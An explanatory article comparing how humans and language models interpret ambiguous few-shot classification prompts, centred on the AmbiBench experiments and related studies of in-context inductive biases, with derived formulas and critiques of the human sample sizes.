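# Do humans and language models read an ambiguous prompt as the same task?

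## What task ambiguity is and how agreement is measured

A prompt has task ambiguity when its instruction and examples fit more than one task. For example, a prompt might ask for sentences to be labeled X or Y, with "The hawk is in the canyon" labeled X and "The director is in the museum" labeled Y. The label could depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether the place is outdoors. "The hiker is in the meadow" would be Y under the first rule and X under the second. These sentences come from AmbiBench, a set of classification tasks that Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave to both people and language models in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*.

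| Sentence | Label if X stands for an animal | Label if X stands for an outdoor place |
|---|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon | X | X |
| The director is in the museum | Y | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | Y | X |

The hawk and director sentences are ambiguous examples, meaning that the candidate tasks would give them the same labels. The hiker sentence is a disambiguating item because the candidate tasks would label it differently, so the answer reveals the reading. The intended task is the one the experimenter or user has in mind, and it determines which answers count as correct. In the original prompt, the intended task concerned the place, so the correct label for the hiker was X. The default reading is the task a person or model assumes when nothing in the prompt decides between the candidates. It can easily differ from the intended task because it depends on the reader rather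 than the writer. A model's "reading" here means the rule its answers follow, whatever goes on inside the model.

People rarely give language models complete specifications. They write a short instruction, perhaps with an example or two, and count on the model to fill the gaps as another person would. If the model infers a different task from the one the person meant, the mismatch can go unnoticed for a long time, because the two tasks may have the same answer on most inputs. Experimenters therefore give people and models the same ambiguous prompt and test both on inputs where the possible tasks have different answers.

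### Many rules fit the same examples

Adding examples narrows the set of rules that fit them, but never to a single rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the classic version of this puzzle, which Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition and "quaddition" equally well. Quaddition is an invented function that gives the same result as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic also doubts that any fact settles which function the person meant. The experiments rely only on the weaker point that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so which rule a given learner adopts is an empirical question.

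A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples. In one experiment in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the prompt paired the list 2, 5 with the answer 2, and the list 4, 3 with the answer 4. The task might be to take the even number or to take the first number. The experimenters intended the even number, and the model's accuracy was 0%. They then reversed the second list to 3, 4, keeping the answer 4, which ruled out the first-number rule, and accuracy rose to 94%. The model could evidently pick out even numbers. Its 0% was a failure only by the standard of the intended task, since the ambiguous examples fit the first-number rule equally well. The experimenters describe the reversed version as unambiguous "at least to an average human". The qualification is needed because "take the power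 of two" also fits those lists, although few people would think of it, given their own inductive bias.

Disambiguating items have the same weakness. If a model answers X for the hiker, it may be sorting by place, but it may also be putting every subject that begins with "h" under X, a rule that also fits the hawk and the director. "The firefighter is in the meadow" would separate those two rules, but some other rule would still fit. Linguists call this arrangement a "poverty of the stimulus" design, after Noam Chomsky's argument that the speech children hear is too thin to fix the grammar they end up with. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) applied it to BERT, an earlier language model, to see whether it generalised by the structure of sentences or by surface features such as the position of a word. The experimenters concluded that more test data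 can eliminate a particular surface rule, but not every alternative. A result such as "the model sorts by place" therefore means only that it sorts by place rather than by animal, and other rules remain possible.

### An ambiguous task is not an ambiguous sentence

Tamkin and colleagues distinguish ambiguous tasks from ambiguous inputs, which researchers had studied for years in search queries, translation and question answering. Their example of an ambiguous input is "The nurse handed the doctor her phone", with the instruction to say whose phone it was. The task is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to carry it out. The hawk prompt is an ambiguous task because the reader understands every sentence but doesn't know what to do with the prompt.

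Resolving an unclear task takes different information from resolving an unclear pronoun. A third labelled sentence would at least settle whether the labels in the hawk prompt depend on the animal or the place, but a hundred solved pronoun questions would not clarify the nurse's sentence, because the reader would still lack a fact about the nurse and the doctor. So a model's ability to notice an unclear pronoun doesn't show that it can notice an unclear task.

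### How a prompt becomes an answer

Solved examples inside a prompt are called in-context examples. They do not change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, and anything the model learns from them lasts only while they remain in its input. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use such a prompt to classify text. The experimenter joins the labelled examples and one unlabelled item into a single text, finds the probability the model gives each permitted label as the next piece of text, and takes the more probable label as the answer.

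That answer can depend on factors unrelated to the task. Models tend to repeat the most frequent or most recent label in the prompt, and the order of the examples can change the result. Si and colleagues therefore shuffle the examples, use equally many of each label, and correct the model's probabilities for any general bias towards one label. Without these precautions, such a bias could be mistaken for a preference between tasks. Their baseline prompts use the labels 0 and 1. Labels such as "positive" and "negative" would suggest that the task concerns sentiment.

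Base models and feedback-trained models may also respond differently to an ambiguous prompt. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A feedback-trained model is a base model trained further on human demonstrations or ratings so that it follows instructions. Post-training is the broader term for all training after text prediction, including training on long step-by-step reasoning. A base model learns from text by many people who disagreed with one another, and its probabilities may preserve some of that disagreement. Feedback training pushes a model towards answers that raters approve of, which could help it find what a user wants but also narrow the spread of its answers. Testing this hypothesis requires matched pairs of models that differ only in the further training. The early comparisons lacked such pairs. AmbiBench and Si and colleagues both used OpenAI's base model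 davinci and its feedback-trained model text-davinci-002, but the two also differed in their pretraining data, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002.

### Three measures of agreement

"Agreement" between people and models can mean three things, each with its own measure: that both find the intended task, that both fall back on the same default reading, or that the model's probabilities follow the spread of human answers.

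**Accuracy on the intended task** is the share of items answered as the experimenter intended. It is most useful when the prompt contains a clue, such as an instruction that names the category, because accuracy then shows whether the reader used the clue. Without a clue, and with the intended task drawn at random from two candidates, nobody can beat 50% on average. A reader who always sorts by place gets every disambiguating item right when the experimenter meant place and every one wrong when the experimenter meant animal, which averages 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Because a 50% average can hide a very strong default, the experimenter has to report accuracy separately for each intended task.

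**The rate of a default reading** is the share of disambiguating items that a person or model answers as a given rule would. Si and colleagues call it h-accuracy, where h is the rule. Let h₁ and h₂ be two rules that each assign one of two labels to any text x. Every example in the prompt satisfies h₁(x) = h₂(x), and every test item satisfies h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). Then

h₁-accuracy = (test items that the model labels as h₁ would) ÷ (all test items).

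With only two permitted labels, an answer that disagrees with h₁ must agree with h₂, so the two rates always add up to 1. If a model sorts by place on 90% of the items, it sorts by animal on 10%. Despite its name, h-accuracy measures the model's preference between two rules, neither of which is the correct one. A rate near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may be guessing, switching between the rules, or giving the same label every time. Giving the same label every time produces a rate of 50% because the experimenters balance the test items.

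The same idea works for people, even without an intended task. In an experiment in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), participants studied made-up instructions with their outputs, then judged a new instruction that several generalisations would fit. The experimenters wanted to measure participants' preferences without teaching them any, so for one of the three preferences, six of the new trials supported it and six went against it. Participants as a group showed all three preferences, but individuals varied. One participant's answers followed all three, and another's followed only two. In general, a default reading among people is one that most of them share, but not all.

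**Match with human responses** measures how closely a model's probabilities over answers follow the answers people give, right or wrong, including dissenting ones. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood. For each human answer, the experimenter takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it and reverses the sign, then averages the results over all answers. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A probability of 1 scores 0 nats, 0.5 scores 0.69, and 0.01 scores 4.61. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses this score on Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from psychological experiments.

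### A worked example

Suppose that 70 people in 100 sort the hiker sentence by animal and 30 sort it by place. One model puts 99% of its probability on the answer that follows from the animal reading. Its average score against these people is

−(0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01) ≈ 1.39 nats.

Another model puts 70% on the same answer and scores

−(0.7 × ln 0.70 + 0.3 × ln 0.30) ≈ 0.61 nats.

Both models give the majority reading the higher probability, so an experimenter who recorded only the more probable label would find them identical, each matching 70 of the 100 people. The log-likelihood separates them because the more confident model gave almost no probability to an answer that nearly a third of people chose. That model scores worse than a coin toss, which scores 0.69. No model that gives everyone the same probabilities can score below 0.61 here, because the average is lowest when those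 probabilities equal the human shares. Binz and colleagues report both the log-likelihood and how often a model's top answer matches the person's, which helps distinguish overconfidence from a preference for a different answer.

If the experimenter's intended task is the place, which is the minority reading, people are only 30% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of four possible models when the experimenter takes the more probable label as the model's answer.

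| Probability on the animal reading | More probable reading | Accuracy on the intended task (place) | Negative log-likelihood against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | animal | 0% | 1.39 |
| 70% | animal | 0% | 0.61 |
| 50% | neither | 50%, by coin toss | 0.69 |
| 1% | place | 100% | 3.23 |

The model in the second row matches people as closely as these figures allow but always misses the intended task, while the model in the last row always finds the intended task but matches people worst. If the experimenter had meant animal, the accuracies would be reversed but the log-likelihoods would not change. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model responds as people do, and a close match with people doesn't guarantee that a model will do what a particular user meant.

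Raw log-likelihoods are hard to compare between experiments because guessing among ten options gives a lower log-likelihood than guessing between two. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) rescales the score as (ln k − NLL) ÷ ln k, where k is the number of options and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. Guessing then scores 0, and giving every human answer a probability of 1 scores 1. On this scale, the 99% model in the example scores about −1.00 and the 70% model only 0.12. The 70% model scores low even though it reproduces the human shares exactly, because people disagree with each other. A rescaled score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much they disagree.

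A 70/30 split can also arise in two ways. Out of 100 people, 70 may always sort by animal and 30 always by place, or each person may sort by animal about 70% of the time. The pooled rate is the same in both cases, but they differ in how well a person's first answer predicts the second. The Psych-201 transcripts allow this comparison because each contains a participant's whole session. If people are consistent, a model that uses the first answer to infer how a person sorts can bring its log loss on the second close to zero, for an average of about 0.31 nats over the two answers. A model that keeps predicting 70/30 averages 0.61 nats.

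## Finding the intended task from instructions and examples

AmbiBench, which Tamkin and colleagues released in December 2022, measures accuracy on the intended task. They used it to test two ways of making a task clear: naming it in an instruction and giving more examples. People scored highest when the instruction named the task, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 beat them when both had only examples. All the models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

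### The six tasks

Each AmbiBench task depends on one of six features. The features form three pairs, and each sentence varies in both features of its pair.

| Pair of features | Sentence template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (human or animal) and location (indoor or outdoor) | The *subject* is in the *location*. | The bear is in the museum. |
| Leader (religious or secular) and pronoun (he or she) | *Pronoun* is in the *indoor location* with the *leader*. | She is in the museum with the judge. |
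| Noun (proper or common) and negation (negated or affirmed) | *Noun* *verb phrase* in the *indoor location*. | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. |

A program fills these templates from short lists, such as ten professions, ten animals, ten indoor places and ten outdoor places. It picks each feature's value with probability 1/2, independently of the other feature. The lists allow 400 different sentences for each of the first two pairs and 2,000 for the third.

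Templates let the experimenters control exactly how ambiguous a prompt is, which would be hard with natural sentences. The paper uses templates throughout, except in one small test with commands for cloud storage. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the results may extend to natural text, citing Nelson Liu and colleagues (2021), who found that performance on synthetic data correlates strongly with performance on natural data. But that work compared question-answering systems, so it is weak evidence about how people or models interpret an ambiguous task.

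The features also differ in how much a reader must know to detect them. Sorting by subject or location requires knowing that a boar is an animal and a marsh is outdoors. Sorting by negation only requires looking for "not", and sorting by pronoun only requires reading the first word. Tamkin and colleagues left out features such as capital letters and full stops because models receive text in chunks, which might make such details harder for them to detect than for people. But in their template, sentences with a common noun always begin with "The" and those with a proper noun always begin with a name. A reader could therefore get every proper-noun item right by checking for "The", without knowing what a proper noun is.

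### The prompts and the models

Each prompt begins with an instruction. An informative instruction names the category, for example by telling the reader to output X if the sentence contains a proper noun and Y otherwise. The uninformative version is "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise". To check that the phrase "[category withheld]" was not affecting the results, the experimenters replaced it with the made-up word "wug" in prompts for davinci and text-davinci-002. The accuracy of both models stayed the same.

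The uninformative wording still has a flaw, because the experimenters used the same sentence in every prompt, even when X stood for the absence of a feature. In one sample prompt, X marks the sentences without a proper noun, so the full instruction would have been to output X if the sentence *does not* contain a proper noun. A participant who took the redacted version literally would have looked for something the X sentences had in common, and might have been slower to think of something they all lacked.

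The experimenters wrote the prompts in two formats and averaged the results. One format puts an arrow before each label, and the other puts "Q" before each sentence and "A" before each label. Each model received 720 prompts in each condition.

| Models | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ada, babbage, curie and davinci | Base | 1.3 billion for babbage, 6.7 billion for curie, 175 billion for davinci; unpublished for ada |
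| AI21 Studio's Jurassic-1 Jumbo (j1-jumbo) | Base | 178 billion |
| OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | Feedback-trained | Unpublished |
| T0++ and Flan-T5 | Trained further on a large collection of written task instructions | 11 billion each |

Tamkin and colleagues added Flan-T5 in the version of the paper that they presented at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference.

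### When the instruction names the task

In the first experiment, each prompt contained an instruction, two ambiguous examples and a disambiguating item. In one prompt, the instruction was to output X if the sentence referred to a human. The examples were "The horse is in the woodlands", labelled Y, and "The student is in the laboratory", labelled X. The item was "The mountain lion is in the film studio". The two examples fit a rule about humans and a rule about indoor places equally well, and the mountain lion would be X under the indoor rule, so the reader needs the instruction to know that the answer is Y.

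Participants saw the whole prompt at once. They typed their answer into a text box instead of choosing from buttons, to match the models' setup. For the models, the experimenters looked at the probability of the correct label.

With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they had to on average. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this to readers understanding the format but choosing between X and Y at random, although people scored 100% on negation, so they were not guessing there. Several base models scored lower. Curie, babbage, ada and j1-jumbo often produced a different letter, such as Z, which is an understandable mistake for models trained only to continue text, since Z usually follows X and Y.

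With the informative instruction, people scored perfectly on five of the six features. The two large feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, came close. Every other model did poorly, including the smaller feedback-trained models and davinci and j1-jumbo, which are among the largest in the study.

The result for the two large feedback-trained models is good evidence that they used the instruction. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick had earlier tested models with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and their results suggested that even the best models made little use of an instruction's meaning. On an ordinary benchmark, the examples or the format may be enough to identify the task, in which case a model can ignore the instruction and still do well. AmbiBench rules this out because its examples fit both tasks.

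The failures of the smaller base models are harder to interpret, because an invalid letter counts as wrong whether or not the model had identified the task. If curie produced a Z with the uninformative instruction, it may have done the same with the informative one. Tamkin and colleagues checked that every model eventually learned to answer only X or Y, but only at the end of prompts with 20 examples, and the prompts in this test had two. Davinci is a clearer case. It did poorly even though it had 175 billion parameters and the instruction stated the rule plainly, and Tamkin and colleagues do not list it among the models that often gave other letters.

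The human scores come from very few people. The experimenters recruited 51 participants for one condition and 33 for the other, and each participant answered a single prompt. The paper's appendix calls the larger condition "unambiguous", presumably a slip for "uninformative". That leaves 33 people for the informative condition, or five or six for each feature. If people were 90% accurate on a feature, six participants would all answer correctly about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). On the one feature where people were not perfect, a single mistake would have lowered the score by 17 to 20 percentage points.

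The models' scores are more reliable, with about 120 prompts for each feature. People clearly followed the informative instruction far better than davinci did. The small gap between people and text-davinci-003 is much less certain, and might have closed or widened with more participants. The claim in the paper's introduction that the largest feedback-trained models matched or outperformed people in every condition is too strong. The abstract's wording, that these models "approach or exceed" human accuracy, fits the results better.

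### When only examples narrow the task

In the second experiment, every prompt had the uninformative instruction, so readers had to work out the task from examples. The program chose one feature at random and used it for all 20 sentences in a sequence. Participants saw the sentences one at a time, typed X or Y, and then saw the correct answer. Each model received 720 sequences. Most of these models predict text from left to right, so the experimenters could submit all 20 labelled sentences at once and look up the probability of each label given only the text before it.

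A sequence from the paper shows how the examples narrow the task. The intended task is to label outdoor places X.

| Sentence | Answer if the subject matters | Answer if the location matters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photographer is in the restaurant | Unknown | Unknown | Y |
| The mountain lion is in the river | X | X | X |
| The hiker is in the cave | Y | X | X |
| The butterfly is in the grocery store | X | Y | Y |

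The reader can only guess the answer to the first sentence. That answer, Y, fits two rules: humans are Y, or indoor places are Y. The mountain lion differs from the photographer in both features, so both rules give X and the reader still can't choose between them. The hiker is a disambiguating item because its answer, X, fits only the location rule. Once the reader learns that answer, every later sentence has a definite answer.

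### How well an ideal learner would do

Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with an ideal learner, which they call a Bayesian oracle, to see how much room for improvement there was. They describe the oracle as performing at chance until the examples determine the task, and perfectly from then on. The paper gives no formula for the oracle's accuracy, but one can be derived from the design.

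Suppose that the learner considers only four rules, because either of the two features may determine the label and X may stand for either value of that feature. The first labelled example always rules out two of the four and leaves one for each feature. Each later example separates the remaining two rules if exactly one of its features differs from the first sentence. Since the program picks the features independently, this happens with a probability of 1/2. After n examples, where n is at least 1, the probability that both rules still fit is therefore

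(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = 2^(−(n−1)).

The oracle is always right if the task is settled and right half the time if it is not, so its expected accuracy on the next sentence is

1 × (1 − 2^(−(n−1))) + 1/2 × 2^(−(n−1)) = 1 − 2^(−n).

Before the first example, its accuracy is 50%.

A learner can do better than this, because it doesn't always need to know the task to know the answer. In the sequence above, the mountain lion had to be X whichever feature mattered, but an oracle that performs at chance until the task is settled would get it right only half the time. While both rules still fit, they agree on half of the new sentences. A learner that uses this is always right on those sentences and right half the time on the others, which averages 3/4. Its expected accuracy is

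1 × (1 − 2^(−(n−1))) + 3/4 × 2^(−(n−1)) = 1 − 2^(−(n+1)).

| Examples seen | Oracle as the paper describes it | Learner that also uses agreement between the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The better learner is always one example ahead of the oracle. Over a sequence of 20 sentences, it makes one mistake on average, while the oracle makes 1.5. If the paper's curve follows the written description, it slightly understates the best possible performance on the first few sentences.

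A default reading would lower this average only if the reader kept it after an example had contradicted it. Until then, it does as well as a coin toss, because the intended feature is chosen at random.

### People and models against the ideal

All of the models fell well short of the oracle. Text-davinci-002 did best and, to the experimenters' surprise, outperformed the human participants by a statistically significant margin. Text-davinci-003 also beat the participants, who did about as well as j1-jumbo and curie. Those two models did better than OpenAI's remaining models. T0++ and Flan-T5 did worse. T0++ usually produced a noun in the arrow format and never gave a valid answer there, and it was close to chance in the other format.

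People and models can fall short of the oracle even if they reason well, because the derivation assumes that the learner knows which two features could matter, and nobody told the participants or the models. A participant might reasonably have wondered whether the label depended on the sentence's length, the subject's first letter, or whether the subject belonged in that location. Suppose that a reader considers 16 features instead of two, and that each wrong feature fits a new example by chance half the time. Fifteen wrong rules remain after the first example, and four more examples reduce the expected number to about one. The ideal learner has only one wrong rule left after the first example, so this reader would be several examples behind even if every inference were sound.

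This also suggests why text-davinci-002 may have done better than people. Its training may have made it more likely to guess simple categories, such as animals or places, than the stranger ones a person might consider. That would help on AmbiBench, where all of the answers are simple categories, but perhaps not elsewhere. The experiment can't test this explanation because it records only X and Y answers. Models with high accuracy also couldn't always name the category.

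People and curie reached similar accuracy when learning from examples here, but in the first experiment people followed the informative instruction almost perfectly and curie did poorly. The human average could also combine participants who found the rule with others who kept guessing, but the averages in the paper can't show whether it did.

### How far to trust the human scores

The second experiment had 96 participants, 16 for each feature, and each completed one sequence. At an accuracy of 80%, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for all 96 answers, 20 points for 16 answers, and 3 points for a model's 720 sequences. The experiment can therefore support an overall comparison between people and text-davinci-002, but it has little power to show which features people find easy.

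The experimenters tried to put people and models in the same position. They recruited a new person for each sequence so that people, like the models, could not learn from earlier ones. But participants in pilot runs became confused or frustrated and quit, so the final version opened with a short explanation that the models did not receive. Participants were told to continue the pattern, and that it might become clearer over time and some information might be missing on purpose. If this explanation had any effect, it probably raised the human scores.

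Fatigue would have lowered the participants' accuracy scores. They had to stay attentive through 20 similar sentences, while a model processes the twentieth sentence the same way as the first. They were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and earned $12 to $13 an hour. Most spent between four and eight minutes on the task, about 12 to 24 seconds per sentence. Tamkin and colleagues saw no sign of bots or random guessing, and many participants left thoughtful comments. But someone who has found the rule can still type the wrong letter, and the accuracy score does not distinguish this error from a failure to find the rule.

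Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling text-davinci-002 "superhuman" because their participants were a sample from one population and may have been tired or distracted. The results support the narrower claim that text-davinci-002 found these particular rules from examples more reliably than paid online participants did in a single attempt. Participants who had practice, or who knew the two candidate features, might have come much closer to the ideal learner.

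### Size and feedback training together

The most unexpected result of the second experiment was that model size and feedback training interacted. Each made performance worse in one comparison and better in another.

| | Curie scale | Davinci scale |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | curie: about as accurate as people | davinci: less accurate than curie |
| Feedback-trained model | text-curie-001: less accurate than curie | text-davinci-002: more accurate than people |

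Among the base models, davinci did reliably worse than curie, even though it has about 26 times as many parameters. Among the feedback-trained models, the larger one did much better. Feedback training lowered accuracy for curie and greatly raised it for davinci, so experimenters who tested only one size would have reached opposite conclusions about whether it helps models find the intended task, depending on which size they chose.

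Tamkin and colleagues conclude that large size and feedback training together let models approach or exceed human accuracy, and that neither is enough alone. This is accurate for the first experiment, where only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came near human accuracy. In the second experiment, it is accurate only for exceeding human accuracy, not for approaching it. Curie, which had neither, did about as well as the participants, and so did j1-jumbo, which was large but had no feedback training.

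Some of the gain at davinci scale could also come from the newer generation of models rather than from feedback training. The feedback-trained model tested at curie scale was text-curie-001, but the ones at davinci scale were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI counted as part of a later generation, GPT-3.5. The experimenters did not test text-davinci-001, the feedback-trained model from the earlier generation.

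"Feedback training" also covers different methods. *Update to Mysteries of Mode Collapse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes OpenAI's description of how it trained the two large models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations written by people and model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human preferences, scores highly. Tamkin and colleagues credit RLHF for the results in their conference abstract, but text-davinci-002, the best model in the second experiment, was not trained with it. In the paper itself, they use the broader and safer term "human feedback data".

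Both kinds of training were meant to make models follow instructions, so it isn't obvious why either should help with ambiguous examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that some of the training data paired unclear instructions with examples that clarified them. They could not check this directly because OpenAI had not released the data, but they found support for it when they fine-tuned davinci on their own ambiguous examples.

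### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of AmbiBench on models from 2025 or 2026. Repeating the original comparison exactly would be difficult because OpenAI has replaced its original base models. The replacement, described on the *davinci-002* page of OpenAI's developer documentation, is a different model from text-davinci-002 despite the similar name. Testing newer models would be easier because Tamkin and colleagues published their code and data. However, a current model's training data may include the benchmark, so a careful rerun would need new features and new word lists.

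Recent benchmarks with similar aims mostly test something else. *AmbiBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the original benchmark of that name, consists of 240 tasks for AI agents that operate smartphone apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. *AM-Bench* (2026) also tests agents on incompletely specified tasks. An agent can fail such a task because it misread the request, couldn't carry out the steps, or didn't ask a question when it should have. The original AmbiBench avoids most of this uncertainty about the cause because its answers are X or Y, which even the smallest models could produce after enough examples.

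*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports the closest recent experiment. Qwen-235B-A22B and Qwen-30B-A3B received pairs of items without being told how the items were related. One task paired countries with sports, and the other paired companies with people associated with them, such as founders. Some prompts used ambiguous examples, and others used examples that identified the relation. For instance, pairing a company with someone who both founded and runs it would leave it unclear which of the two relations mattered. Both conditions used the same test questions, so only the examples could cause a difference in accuracy.

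Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples. The experimenters generated 100 prompts for each condition and repeated the procedure five times with different random choices. Both models were consistently more accurate with the identifying examples, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples increased. We would expect a growing gap from the ideal learner, because only the identifying examples can rule out a wrong task. The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show whether people given the same pairs would have needed fewer of them.

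## Which task is assumed when nothing settles it

When AmbiBench's instruction doesn't name the category, the prompt doesn't indicate which feature matters, so the answers should reveal default readings. The 50% average across a pair of features doesn't show these defaults. Accuracy on one feature alone can also mislead, because a preference raises the score on one feature by as much as it lowers the score on the other.

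### Why two scores add up to 100%

Tamkin and colleagues give a sample prompt in which "The student was not in the hotel lobby" is labeled X and "Lebron James is in the theatre" is labeled Y. The item to classify is "Christopher Nolan could not be in the house". A reader who sorts by negation answers X because the sentence contains "not", while one who sorts by proper nouns answers Y because it begins with a name. The intended feature was the proper noun, so Y was correct. But the program could have produced an identical prompt with negation as the intended feature, which would have made X correct.

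The same is true of every prompt in this condition. Let v stand for everything the reader sees: the instruction, the two labelled examples and the item. The program picks all of these in the same way whichever feature it will use for scoring, so v has the same distribution in both cases. Let q(v) be the probability that a reader answers v as the negation rule would. If the reader always answers X or Y, the probability of the proper-noun answer is 1 − q(v). Averaging over prompts gives

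expected accuracy on negation = E[q(v)]

expected accuracy on proper nouns = E[1 − q(v)] = 1 − E[q(v)].

The two scores add up to 100% for any reader who gives only valid answers, whatever the reader prefers and however much that preference varies from prompt to prompt. If a model sometimes gives other letters, the total drops by its share of invalid answers. For example, if it answers Z a fifth of the time, its two scores add up to 80%.

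E[q(v)] is the rate of the default reading. An experimenter can therefore estimate it from both scores together by counting every answer that follows the negation rule, including those marked wrong. This works only because the instruction leaves out the category. An informative instruction makes the prompts for the two features different, and a reader who follows it can score 100% on both.

### The perfect score on negation

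Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people scored 100% on negation, even with the category withheld, because an inductive bias makes negation especially noticeable to people but not to models. If that bias is stable, people should also have sorted by negation when the intended feature was the proper noun, and so scored about 0%.

In their discussion of the results, Tamkin and colleagues don't mention this prediction or comment on proper nouns. They describe 50% as the general result and negation as the exception. If taken literally, that would put proper nouns near 50% too. Both groups of participants saw the same kind of prompt, so a preference of any kind would not be expected to produce 100% on one feature and 50% on the other. Only chance or a fault in the randomisation could explain that difference.

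With so few people, a moderate preference for negation could well have produced a unanimous result by chance. The condition had 51 participants for six features, so about eight or nine people answered the negation prompts. Eight people guessing at random would all answer correctly once in 256 attempts, and the chance of this happening on at least one of six features is about 2%, so pure guessing is unlikely. But if 80% of people sort by negation, a group of eight will all do so about 17% of the time. With eight correct answers out of eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 100%.

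The proper-noun score determines how strong the evidence is. Suppose eight people answered prompts for each feature, and all eight in the negation group were correct.

| Correct answers on proper nouns | Answers that follow negation, both groups | Estimated preference for negation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 16 of 16 | 100% (79% to 100%) |
| 2 of 8 | 14 of 16 | 88% (62% to 98%) |
| 4 of 8 | 12 of 16 | 75% (48% to 93%) |

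If the two groups had the same preference, a difference at least as large as the one in the last row would occur by chance about 8% of the time. All three rows point towards negation, but only the first would support the claim that nearly everyone shares this default, and the last would barely rule out an even split, if at all. A hundred answers to this one pair of features would reduce the margin of error to less than 10 points in either direction, and each participant would need to answer only one question.

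The other two pairs are harder to interpret. Scores near 50% on both subject and location could mean that participants guessed, or that half of them sorted by subject and half by location. One answer from each participant isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Even a firm preference for negation might actually be a preference for sentence length. In the AmbiBench templates, a negated phrase is always one word longer than its affirmative version ("is not" against "is", or "may not be" against "may be"). In the sample prompt, the student and Christopher Nolan sentences both have eight words and the Lebron James sentence has six. A participant who sorted by length would have given the same answer as one who sorted by negation.

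### Which features GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues measured default readings directly in January 2023. They used real texts instead of templates, and chose davinci and text-davinci-002 mainly because smaller models often did no better than chance on the harder tasks.

In one of their prompts, the reviews labelled 1 were positive and about films, and those labelled 0 were negative and about restaurants, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The experimenters then tested the model on reviews for which the two rules give different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each prompt had 16 ambiguous examples, eight for each label. For each pair of features, they drew three random sets of examples and averaged the results over 1,200 disambiguating items.

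They built these prompts from four kinds of task:

- **Sentiment:** whether a review is positive or negative.
- **Inference:** whether one sentence follows from another.
- **Question answering:** whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no.
- **Toxicity:** whether an online comment is toxic.

For each task, the experimenters set the dataset's label against other features of the text. The table shows how often each model followed the dataset's label. The rest of the time, it followed the competing feature.

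| Dataset's label | Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Topic (films or restaurants) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | A particular word, such as "food" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
| Inference | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
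| Inference | Length of the second sentence | 47.7% | 72.7% |
| Inference | Negation in the second sentence | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Inference | Words shared by the two sentences | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Question answering | First word of the question | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Question answering | Words shared with the passage | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Question answering | Form of the question | 34.0% | 68.0% |
| Question answering | Length of the passage | 37.8% | 74.6% |
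| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Race | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Toxicity | Religion | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to length, punctuation and other surface features, but only text-davinci-002 strongly preferred it to topic. Davinci was close to even at 56%, an average over just three sets of examples. The model might have been close to 56% on all three, or it might have sorted by sentiment with some sets and by topic with others.

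The models differ most clearly on inference and question answering. On these tasks, text-davinci-002 followed the dataset's label in every comparison, while davinci usually followed the competing feature. Si and colleagues describe davinci as preferring shallow features, such as shared words. That description fits its question-answering results, but on inference its strongest preference by far was for genre, meaning whether the text came from government documents or from sources such as fiction. It followed length about as often as the label, and negation less often than the label.

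Neither model had a clear overall preference for or against toxicity, though davinci favoured length and capitals over it by about two to one. The default depends on which two features are being compared. Davinci followed capitals on 68% of items when the alternative was toxicity but on only 8% when it was sentiment. For length, the figures were 63% and 2%. So a model that ignores length in one setting may follow it in another. Similarly, people might not prefer negation to the subject or the location, even if they all preferred it to proper nouns.

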